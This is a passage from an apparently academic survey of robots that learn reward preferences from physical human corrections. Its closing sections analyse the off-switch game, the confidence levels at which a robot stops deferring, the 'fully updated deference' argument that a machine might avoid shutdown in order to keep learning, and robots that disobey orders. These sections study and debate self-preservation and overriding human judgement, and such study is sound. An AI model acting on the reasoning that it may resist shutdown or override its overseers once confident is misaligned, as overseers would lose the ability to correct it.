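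The experimenters set the goal. They could not observe what each person privately wanted, so they showed everyone the arm's original path and the path it should follow, and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible. With the learning arm, people used less force and spent less time pushing in all three tasks, and the cup's path was closer to the one they had been shown. All these differences were highly significant. The volunteers also rated the arms on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better:

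| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how they wanted the task done | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in the last row was not significant. One volunteer said that after a hard enough push the learning arm seemed "to fall into another mode". Results with impedance control improved slightly on the second attempt, while results with learning did not, perhaps because a spring-like arm is easier to get used to.

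An arm under impedance control can't learn, so people had to keep correcting it, which makes the large gaps elsewhere in the table less surprising. A comparison with the path-bending arm would have been a harder test, but Losey and colleagues made it only in simulation. The study does show that people with no experience of the arm can redirect it during a 15-second movement. However, the experimenters had already given the arm the one feature that mattered in each task, so the study doesn't show whether it can discover a preference that nobody has specified.

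The second study tested how the arm should learn when it has several features to choose from. Twelve people, eleven with technical backgrounds, taught it the height and angle at which to hold a cup. In one task only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other both weights were. The experimenters again demonstrated the goal. They also told the volunteers which features the arm used and whether it learned them all at once or one at a time.

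When both weights were wrong, the one-at-a-time arm ended with weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but learned the height significantly less well. This may be because it learned nothing about height from pushes that tilted the cup more than they lowered it. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and the volunteers said that it better understood what they meant to change and that they had less to undo.

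Even so, people did not push significantly harder or longer with one version than with the other, and the paths the arm followed had similar regret overall. One-at-a-time learning mostly improved the weights the arm had at the end. Better weights would matter if the arm used them for the next cup, but Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when an arm should carry over what it has learned to a new task.

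### When another push makes the estimate worse

The rule always adds the same multiple of the change in feature totals, whether the estimate is far from the truth or almost right. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, worked out when updates of this kind bring the estimate closer to the person's true weights θ*. Write e for the present error, θ* − θ̂, and g for the change that a push suggests. The error shrinks exactly when

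$$\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2 < 2\alpha\,(e\cdot g)$$

With one weight, an update reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is smaller than twice the remaining error. With several weights, accidental changes also count against the push.

In the coffee example, the arm starts with a laptop weight of 0 and the true weight is −1, so the error starts at 1. The sideways push that also lifts the cup changes the all-at-once estimate to −0.6 for the laptop and +0.4 for height, which reduces the error to about 0.57. If the person gives a second push with the same effect, the weights become −1.2 and +0.8, and the error rises to about 0.82. The same two pushes reduce the one-at-a-time arm's error to 0.4 and then 0.2. A third would raise it to 0.8, because the laptop weight would overshoot to −1.8. Mehta and colleagues describe an arm that alternates between avoiding a pitcher and approaching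 it because the person keeps overcorrecting.

The solution adds an adjustment to every update. Before anyone uses the arm, a neural network trains on simulated people who push imprecisely, and it learns adjustments that reduce the error for as many of their pushes as possible. The adjustment can never be larger than the original update, so the person's push still affects the result.

Twelve volunteers then taught a seven-jointed arm three ways of carrying a cup past a pitcher and a plate. They spent less time correcting this arm than a one-at-a-time arm, and its final behaviour had less regret. With the one-at-a-time arm, some people pushed for a long time without getting the behaviour they were asked to teach, and others gave up after a few corrections. These results are less favourable to one-at-a-time learning than those of the earlier study.

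Part of the improvement probably came from better starting information. The designers gave the network a prior over what people were likely to want, which included the goals of two of the three tasks. In a simulation where that prior was wrong, the adjusted arm did no better than the others.

### Keeping track of what the arm doesn't know

A fixed learning rate also treats the tenth push like the first. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replaced it with one that depends on how uncertain the robot still is. Their method is a Kalman filter, a standard way of combining a running estimate with noisy measurements. For a single feature and a person whose preferences don't change, it amounts to

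$$K = \frac{PH}{H^2P + N}, \qquad \hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + K\,[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)], \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1 - KH)\,P$$

K now stands for the learning rate, not the stiffness of the spring. P is the variance of the estimate, N is the noise in the person's corrections, and H is how much the feature's total on the best path changes when the feature's weight changes.

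Suppose P starts at 1, H is 0.5 and N is 0.25. The learning rate is 1 for the first correction, 0.67 for the second and 0.5 for the third, while the variance falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.33, then 0.25. Early corrections therefore move the estimate more than later ones. With several features, these numbers become matrices, so the robot can learn quickly about one feature and slowly about another. If the robot assumes that the person's preferences may drift, it adds a little variance back each time and never becomes completely certain.

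In Losey and O'Malley's example, a laptop sits beside a part of the table that the person is happy for the cup to cross. A push away from the laptop also moves the cup away from that area. A robot that keeps only a best estimate concludes that it should avoid both. A robot that also keeps the variances can be confident about avoiding the laptop but still unsure about that part of the table.

The robot can use its uncertainty about the feature weights in two ways. While someone is available to correct it, it can choose a starting position that brings its path close to the features it is unsure about. If the laptop is nowhere near the path, H is zero, and the robot can't learn anything about the laptop from a local correction. The variance after a correction doesn't depend on what the correction is, so the robot can compare starting positions in advance. Choosing a starting position this way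 restores some of the information gathering that the QMDP approximation removes. Once the person has left, the robot can plan cautiously by considering weights one standard deviation above and below its estimate for each feature and preparing for the worst case, which may mean avoiding the table altogether.

In simulation, the Kalman filter learned faster and with less regret than the simpler update rule, even though the researchers set that rule's learning rate at each iteration to match the filter's average. The simulated person corrected only the worst point on each path, as a bad teacher might in practice. Choosing the situation helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other hardly at all. The robot chose from 48 arrangements of starting point, laptop and table, which are easy to change in simulation but harder to change while someone is using the laptop. It also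 learned only between complete runs of the task, and Losey and O'Malley did not test the method with people.

### Pushes that only make sense together

The derivation assumed that pushes are independent once θ is fixed. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this assumption leads the robot to the wrong conclusion. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the right place but stretches or squeezes the bag a little. The second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push separately from the second learns that the person doesn't care about the bag.

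Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence. After each of the K pushes so far, they bend the path as before, which gives a series of paths ξ₁ to ξ_K. For a candidate θ, the score is

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta^{K-k} R(\xi_k;\theta) - \kappa\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert u_k\rVert^2$$

The first sum adds the rewards of the paths, with δ giving less weight to the earlier ones. The second subtracts the effort of the pushes u_k, multiplied by a constant κ. The robot then compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the highest score that anyone with those reward parameters could have reached with the same number of pushes:

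$$P(\text{pushes} \mid \theta) \approx e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}$$

If the person didn't care about the bag, they could have scored higher by spending the second push on something else. If they do care, the two pushes together are close to the best possible for someone who can move only one arm at a time. The robot therefore concludes that the person cares about the bag, although the first push alone suggested that they didn't.

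Nine people each corrected a pair of real robot arms five times, and the robot had to identify which of three possible rewards the experimenters had asked them to teach. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the corrections as a sequence, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated the corrections as independent. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, so treating the corrections as independent made them useless for this task. A robot that waits for the final path also can't improve until the person has finished.

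Considering the sequence does not always help enough to justify the extra computation. In an online version, 15 people steered simulated robots with arrow keys. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, because people could correct nearly everything that was wrong with the path. The sequence was clearly better only with a team of two. The method also needs D*(θ) for each candidate reward, which requires searching over both when and how to push. Li and colleagues do that search before the task begins, which is practical for three candidates but becomes harder as the number of candidates grows. The simpler rule lets the weights take any value and needs no such search.

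## When a correction is misread

A single push usually changes several features, and any of them could be the reason for it. One-at-a-time learning attributes the push to only one feature, but that feature still has to be on the list the designers supplied.

Suppose the coffee arm can measure path length and height above the table but not closeness to the laptop. The person gives the sideways push from the earlier example, which accidentally raised the height total by 0.2, so the arm's weight on height goes from 0 to +0.4. The best of its four routes is now the straight, high one, so the arm carries the cup higher but still over the laptop. More pushes won't help, because the straight route is shorter than the detour at any given height, so the arm will prefer it whatever weight it puts on height.

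Keeping a full belief over the weights does not solve this problem. Bayes' rule divides the probability among the rewards the robot can represent, so it favours the least bad one even when all of them explain the correction poorly.

### Learning less from a push that makes no sense

A robot can also check whether any of the rewards it is considering explains the push. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) measures this with β, the reliability parameter of the Boltzmann model. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with θ. If some reward makes the person's behaviour look sensible, β is high for that reward. If the person looks erratic under every reward, β is low for all of them, and the robot's list of features may be at fault. The researchers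 call β the robot's *situational confidence*. They hold the overall size of θ fixed so that they can compare values of β.

Estimating both together takes too long while someone is pushing, so the arm uses a shortcut. It looks at how much a feature changed on the intended path and finds the smallest push u* that would have changed it by the same amount. The estimate is then

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_h\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

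where u_h is the actual push, k is the number of directions in which a person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. The idea is that someone who wanted to change this feature would not have wasted much force on anything else.

In one example, a robot arm holds a cup that can move only sideways and up or down, so k is 2, and λ is 1. The arm's model includes the cup's height but not the laptop. One person wants the cup higher and pushes up with 6 newtons, but their hand slips and adds 2 newtons sideways. The squared force is 40, and the upward push alone would have needed only 36, so β̂ is 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25. Another person wants the cup off the laptop and pushes sideways with 6 newtons and up with 2. The squared force is again 40, but the same change in height needed only 4, so β̂ is 2/(2 × 36), or about 0.03. The two people pushed equally hard, but the arm's confidence that the push was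 about height is nine times lower for the second person.

The arm converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push, using data from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then multiplies the usual update by p:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, p\,[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)]$$

With p = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with p = 0 the arm learns nothing. In the full method p also depends on the new θ̂, so the arm must solve the equation numerically. If p is 0.1 in the coffee example, the weight on height rises to only 0.04 and the arm keeps the cup low. The arm still crosses the laptop unless the person holds it away.

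To test the estimate, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a real arm once each, then varied which features the robot was assumed to know. The estimate, β̂, was significantly higher when these included the feature the person had meant to change. Pushes meant to change a missing feature also changed the known features considerably, so a robot that relied on every push would have learned much that was wrong.

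Twelve volunteers then corrected an arm that learned as they pushed. It carried a cup too high in some tasks and at the wrong angle in others, and it had the relevant feature only half the time. Estimating β significantly reduced regret when the feature was missing, but made no significant difference when it was present. Volunteers found that the arm picked up fewer unintended lessons but did not rate it better at understanding or completing the task, roughly as one would expect from a method that ignores pushes it can't explain.

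The method can also infer the wrong reward with high confidence. In a test with demonstrations, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a preference that was not on the robot's list. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every reward. From another, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Giving the robot a richer set of rewards makes this kind of mistake more likely, because some reward will fit almost any single push, and only more varied evidence can expose the error.

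Low confidence is also ambiguous, because the robot cannot tell from β alone whether it lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people move. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the best path under the robot's reward lowered it immediately and then kept it just above the surface. A single demonstration therefore produced low confidence even though the robot had the right feature. All 12 demonstrations together did identify the feature.

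### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that cannot explain a push might ask the person for more information. A full demonstration would teach it what matters and how much it matters at the same time, so in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) the robot asks only about the missing feature. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the person gives several *feature traces*, each a movement from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is absent. For the laptop, the person starts with the gripper above it and moves the gripper away until they are comfortable with the distance.

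A neural network learns the feature φ as a number between 0 and 1 for every state. It trains on pairs of states from each trace, using

$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

and adjusts φ so that earlier states tend to rank above later ones. It also learns to treat the starting points of different traces as equal, and likewise their end points. One short movement provides many comparisons. A trace of 39 states, the average in one set of experiments, has 741 pairs.

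The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain with its earlier features. Closeness to the laptop is now the feature that changed most, so the ordinary update gives it a negative weight, and the arm plans a path around the laptop.

When an expert provided traces on a real arm, this method came closer to the true reward than a network that learned from full demonstrations, no matter how many traces or demonstrations the robots received, up to ten. Twelve volunteers then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out using the real arm. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than the researchers' own, though a study this small could miss a moderate difference. An expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. Bobu and colleagues also told the volunteers which features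 to teach, so the study does not show whether people can identify what bothered them about a robot's path. For example, someone who wants the arm to move "comfortably" may not know where to start a trace.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of the method, adds a version without a correction, in which the person teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates how to combine them. Mehta and Losey's rival approach, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), uses no named features. It treats a corrected path as better than small variations on it and learns the reward from those comparisons. In their tests, the robot that was taught features got ten extra demonstrations for every missing feature, but their method still did better whenever a feature was missing.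 The robot was real, but the human was simulated and knew the correct reward, so the comparison leaves out the mistakes real teachers make.

The robot also shouldn't ask for a new feature when it already has the right one but learned it too narrowly. Suppose the arm learned to avoid a laptop that always stood in the same place. If someone moves the laptop and then pushes the arm away from it, the robot can't explain the push and asks for a feature it already has. Repeated requests would fill its feature list with near-duplicates.

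In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023), the robot first checks whether a known feature would have explained the push at the laptop's old position. To do this, it shifts both the planned and the corrected path back to that position. The simulated robot had one feature for a laptop and one for a vase, and the correction at the laptop's new position changed neither. On the shifted paths, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 to 18.6 and the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot concluded that the first feature belonged to the laptop and moved that feature to the new position. The demonstration involved one simulated arm and two objects, and the method assumes that each correction is about a single feature.

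### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A feature trace can be as ambiguous as a push. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the gripper away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui and colleagues tested this case with a cup that the robot had no need to avoid. When they used traces in which the robot moved, all of their models marked the area around both objects as bad, rather than just the area around the laptop.

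The researchers solve this by having the person correct the scene. The robot replays exactly the same motion while the person moves objects until that motion becomes acceptable. The path's length, its height and the arm's posture are the same before and after the edit, so none of them can explain the edit. If the person moves the laptop and leaves the cup alone, the laptop is the only explanation left.

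The robot can learn from such edits only if its description of the scene changes when an object moves. One of their models, the *relational* model, records each object's type, its attributes (such as whether it is fragile) and the gripper's position relative to it. A small network scores every object by the same rule and combines the scores. Only relative positions count, so moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left has the same effect on its score as moving the gripper 20 centimetres to the right. The model can therefore learn from both kinds of correction.

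With scene edits, the relational model learned nearly the right feature in the laptop-and-cup test. Two models that had to learn the relations between objects marked too wide an area, and the original feature-teaching network couldn't connect the feature to the laptop at all. The more flexible models did better in another test, where the arm had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They learned with little error that a closed cup needed no detour. The original network had no information about whether a cup was open, so it treated open and closed cups the same.

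Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and ran each condition with five random seeds. They have not yet done a user study, so nobody knows whether people would think of moving the laptop, or whether they would also put away the cup and bring back the ambiguity. An edit is also a more reliable sign of which object matters than of which relation matters, because moving a laptop away from the arm's path may also move it away from the cup or closer to the edge of the table. To teach a preference about the motion itself, such as a slower approach, a person still has to correct the robot.

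### What the moment of stepping in adds

Corrections differ in timing as well as direction. If someone lets a robot arm travel most of the way before grabbing it, the early part of the path was presumably tolerable. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) asked how much timing helps a robot work out the person's goal. They used recordings of 120 people supervising an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or missed the holes, and people could take hold of it at any time.

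Timing can help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the person's first tug on the arm fits the red hole and the green hole equally well. The red hole is close to the arm's route, so someone who wanted red would step in this early with a probability of only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for someone who wanted green. The timing alone raises the robot's belief in green from 0.50 to 0.75.

In the recordings, combining timing with the position and direction of the first tug gave a better estimate of the goal than either source alone, but only when the data excluded corrections in the last tenth of the movement. When the data included those corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing also didn't improve estimates that already used the point where the person let go, because people usually let go very close to the right hole. Timing therefore helps a robot respond sooner,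 but in this task it did not help the robot learn more precisely where a shape had to go. The result might differ in a task where the end point is a weaker clue to the goal.

The study also found that a model with seven measures of the arm's motion predicted interventions better than the usual Boltzmann model, which assumes that people respond only to the efficiency of the path. Leaving out the arm's distance from the goal improved the predictions for most sets of corrections. People seemed to react more to whether the arm was moving as they expected than to how far it still had to go.

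Wang and Fitzgerald used the same recordings to learn a *value function*, which scores how good each moment of the robot's behaviour is for a given goal. Only 876 of the 3,585 recorded corrections had enough behaviour on both sides of the intervention, because most came in the last tenth of the movement. They turned these 876 into preference pairs, each with a better and a worse piece of behaviour. After the intervention, the person's path counts as better than the one the robot had planned. For the behaviour before the intervention, in one version they assumed that each moment was worse than the last, and in another that the behaviour improved up to some peak and then got worse.

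They tested the values on two tasks. One was to infer which goal the person had in mind, scored by KL divergence, a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the correct one. The other was to forecast how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The runs that they used to choose the model's settings gave these average errors:

| Source of the preference pairs | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting, in seconds |
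|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| The same two paths, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Peak and then decline before the intervention | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The way people corrected the arm best predicted their goal, while the arm's behaviour beforehand best predicted when they would step in. Surprisingly, the values in the third row identified the goal fairly well using only the behaviour that led up to the correction. Combining the second and third rows worked well for both tasks, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data, but it was not significantly better at inferring goals than the point-by-point comparison alone. This is consistent with the earlier finding that timing adds little once the robot has seen the whole correction.

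No robot has yet acted on these values. Wang and Fitzgerald trained them on tasks where the correct goal was known, and they also gave that goal to the forecasting model. A robot that is still learning what the person wants would not have it. Later experiments would need to test whether the values reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

### What it means when nobody pushes

The absence of an intervention is also evidence. In the first coffee example, the person let the cup pass over the laptop, which lowered the probability that they minded from 0.10 to about 0.04. That calculation assumed that someone who minded would push the arm with probability 0.6 and someone who did not mind would bump it with probability 0.05. If the person is looking at a phone half the time, the probability of a push drops to 0.3. With the probability of a bump unchanged, silence lowers the probability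 that the person minds only to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.855), or about 0.08.

A person may also dislike the route they see but decide that correcting it isn't worth the effort. MILE, a method by Korkmaz and Bıyık that Wang and Fitzgerald used as a comparison, allows for this. It assumes that people become likely to step in only when the behaviour they want is better than what they expect from the robot by more than some threshold. In the coffee example, someone with a laptop weight of −1 gains 0.2 from the detour. If the effort of pushing outweighs that gain, at 0.3, they will let the cup go over the laptop every time, and a robot that reads their silence as approval will become increasingly certain of something false. The robot should conclude only that the weight is no stronger than −1.25, the point at which a push becomes worthwhile.

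How readily people step in also depends on the robot's record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm through 64 attempts at the same shape-sorting task. For half of them the arm was set to succeed on 25% of attempts, and for the other half on 75%. The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and miss more of its errors. They found the opposite:

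| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

When the arm's motion was easy to read, people also stepped in about a second earlier with the good robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since the poor robot needed correcting three times as often. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which makes fatigue less likely.

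These rates change what a robot should infer from a push or from silence. Suppose that a good robot and a poor one each have a 10% chance of failing on a new attempt, and that people respond to them as they did in the experiment. After a push, the probability that the attempt was going wrong is about 83% for the poor robot but only 52% for the good one. After silence, it is 1.3% for the poor robot and 0.3% for the good one. A push is therefore weaker evidence of an error when the robot has a good record, and silence is stronger evidence that the attempt is going well.

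Silence was informative in this experiment partly because the participants had little else to do. They also believed the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. Someone working at a laptop while a robot arm brings coffee has less reason to watch it and would probably let more errors pass.

A missed correction can do more damage than an unnecessary one. As Wang and colleagues point out, an unnecessary correction still shows the robot an acceptable way to do the task, while a robot that treats silence as approval may learn that a failure was correct. The check that Lourenço and colleagues designed for moved objects has this weakness. If nobody corrects the arm after the laptop has moved, the robot treats the move as irrelevant.

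A person's silence is easier to interpret just after they push the robot's arm. If the arm changes its path at once and the person lets go, they have probably been watching and have seen how the robot interpreted the correction. This depends on the robot updating immediately. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that when a robot learns from corrections in batches, people may not be able to tell which correction caused a change. They may therefore not notice which one the robot misread.

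People who respond also choose how to respond, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats this choice as further evidence about the reward. If someone switches the robot off when they could have pushed it or spoken to it, that suggests a change of route would not have been enough.

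## When the robot has reason to let itself be stopped

Switching a robot off is the strongest correction a person can make. A push helps only if the robot interprets it correctly. A literal robot can reach an inference ceiling, where no move the person makes convinces it of their real goal, as in the block game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. An off switch works whatever the robot infers, provided the robot does not interfere with the switch.

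A robot with a fixed reward has a reason to avoid being stopped. If the coffee arm earns its reward only when the cup arrives, anything that stops the arm, including its owner, lowers that reward. The arm has this reason even without an instinct for self-preservation because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot that is unsure what the person wants would behave differently.

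### The game and its proof

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot has three options. It can act at once, which earns U. It can switch itself off, which earns 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead, which earns U, or switch it off, which earns 0. The robot and the human receive the same score, as in any CIRL game.

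A rational human allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore earns whichever of U and 0 is larger, and before the robot knows U, it is worth E[max(U, 0)]. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Its advantage is

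$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\}$$

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, both are above zero, so waiting is strictly best.

This works because the human's choice depends on U. If the robot believed the switch was equally likely to be pressed whatever U is, it would expect waiting to earn a weighted average of U and 0. A robot that knew U could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Soares and others, who tried to modify a fixed reward so that a machine would accept shutdown. At best, that made the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

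The proof assumes that the human always decides correctly, knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and is the robot's only source of further information about U. It also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking and that its designers have given it a sound model of what people might want.

### Why deference fades as confidence grows

Suppose the action is worth either +1 or −2, and the robot gives +1 a probability of 0.6. Acting averages −0.2, switching off earns 0, and asking a rational human is worth 0.6. Now let the human choose wrongly with probability ε, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth

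$$0.6(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4 \times 2\varepsilon = 0.6 - 1.4\varepsilon$$

Asking the human is better than switching off as long as ε is below 3/7, or about 43%. The threshold is this high because the robot knows so little that even a poor judge's answer is useful.

If the probability of +1 is 0.9 instead, acting earns 0.7 on average and waiting earns 0.9 − 1.1ε. The robot stops deferring once ε exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. The same calculation for other beliefs gives:

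| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a rational human | Error rate above which the robot stops asking | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −1.10 | 0.30 | 18% | Switches itself off |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 18% | Acts |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% | Acts |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | Acts |

As the robot grows more confident, the human has fewer bad actions to prevent but still vetoes good ones by mistake at the same rate. Beyond some level of confidence, the mistaken vetoes lose more value than the correct ones save, and the robot does better to act without asking. The same is true if asking itself loses some value, even when the human is rational. At a confidence of 0.9, the robot would give up at most 0.2 in value to consult a rational human, and at 0.99 only 0.02.

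A robot that learns from the answers moves down the table. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.6 that the action is good, the human errs 10% of the time, and the robot faces the same decision repeatedly. One approval raises its belief to 0.93, where it tolerates an error rate of 13%, so it asks again. A second approval raises the belief to 0.99 and lowers the tolerance to under 2%, so it stops asking. If the action is bad, there is a 1% chance that the human approves it twice by mistake, after which the robot never asks about it again. A robot that planned ahead would keep asking for longer, because each answer also improves later decisions, but that benefit also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

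Losey and colleagues' coffee arm keeps only its best estimate of the reward parameters, so it would be in the last row from the start. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only boundedly rational, a robot has no reason to leave its switch alone unless it is uncertain, and warns against building AI systems on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

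Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a Boltzmann-rational human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 1, this person allows the action 73% of the time if it is worth +1 and 12% of the time if it is worth −2. Waiting is then worth 0.34 at a belief of 0.6, so the robot asks, but only 0.63 at a belief of 0.9, so it acts. With β = 3, waiting at 0.9 is worth 0.86 and the robot asks again. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they proved that

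$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that curve, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The last term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the human's decision depends more sharply on U. Their example of a robot that should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

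In simulations, the robot earned the most reward when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Designers could strengthen its incentive to wait by making it more uncertain, but this lowered its reward, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

People also make some mistakes more often than others. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a formula for the value of waiting under any belief, with separate error rates for good and bad actions. In the shape-sorting experiment by Wang and colleagues, people wrongly corrected a good robot's successes more often than a poor robot's. If they used an off switch the same way, and the payoffs were still +1 and −2, the formula implies that the good robot would have reason to stop deferring at a lower confidence, about 95% compared with about 99% for the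 poor one.

### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers because it is uncertain might do better with a fourth option, which is to disable the switch, learn U by watching people, and then decide. If it can learn U reliably and without losing any utility, this option is worth E[max(U, 0)], exactly as much as asking a rational human. It is worth more than asking a human who makes mistakes. At a belief of 0.6, learning U is worth 0.6, while asking is worth 0.6 − 1.4ε. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their conclusion, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the lack of other information sources as one of the conditions for deference.

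The article *updated deference*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns this into a general objection. If a machine defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, it has a reason to learn it from them. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to defer. A capable machine can foresee this, so it already has a reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes learning.

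The objection matters only if the machine's way of learning leads it to the wrong goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine whose prior takes for granted that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and leaves only the colour uncertain. The machine guesses blue, and its alarmed programmers try to switch it off. It asks them which colour they like, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips instead.

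The machine's designers might try to make it believe that it cannot learn its goal from human behaviour. *Updated deference* points out that this would also remove the machine's reason to defer. A decision to switch it off is human behaviour too, so the machine would think that decision told it nothing about its goal.

Russell, whose replies appear in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, thinks the objection misdescribes the proposal. A machine that updates by Bayes' rule becomes certain of something false only if its prior gave the truth a probability of zero, so designers should choose a broad prior. Even if the prior narrowly missed the truth, a machine that maximised a reward only 0.1% off might still give people 99.9% of the value they could have had. Russell also points out that "keep observing" is an action that people might object to, for instance if the machine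 is blocking a railway line. The off-switch argument then applies to that action too, so the machine should propose it and wait.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when further evidence is not worth gathering, and then maximises the average of the rewards it still considers possible. He expects this average to be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write. Even with a perfect rule, people still could not stop the machine, although they would not need to.

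The reply about continued observation relies on the same assumption as the original theorem. If the machine expects people to make too many mistakes, it will keep observing without permission. The reply about priors depends on whether designers can include the truth, or at least something close to it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* likewise suggests that the disagreement depends on whether a machine can end up with a wrong model that people cannot correct. Small cases already exist, such as the coffee arm without a laptop feature, which gives the right reward a probability of zero. How much harm such a gap causes depends on what is missing.

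### Obedience under a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a human at each step and decides whether to comply. The robot infers θ from the orders so far and takes the action that is best on average under its belief. Because the ordered action is always one of its options, this robot expects to do at least as well as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is rational; otherwise, the robot has to disobey sometimes to do better.

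In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. When the human was less reliable, the robot eventually gained more by using its own judgement, but it took longer to reach that point because bad orders are poor evidence about θ.

Milli and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the robot has the right list of features. A robot missing some features disobeyed more than it should have, and it could earn less than a robot that obeyed blindly. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct list and still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

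A robot follows an order only if some weights θ would make the ordered action best. Suppose there are two features, and three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. No θ makes the middle action better than both others, so the robot treats an order to take it as a mistake. The coffee arm that cannot measure closeness to the laptop would ignore an order to take the detour for the same reason. With more features, there are more actions that some θ would make best, so the robot follows more orders.

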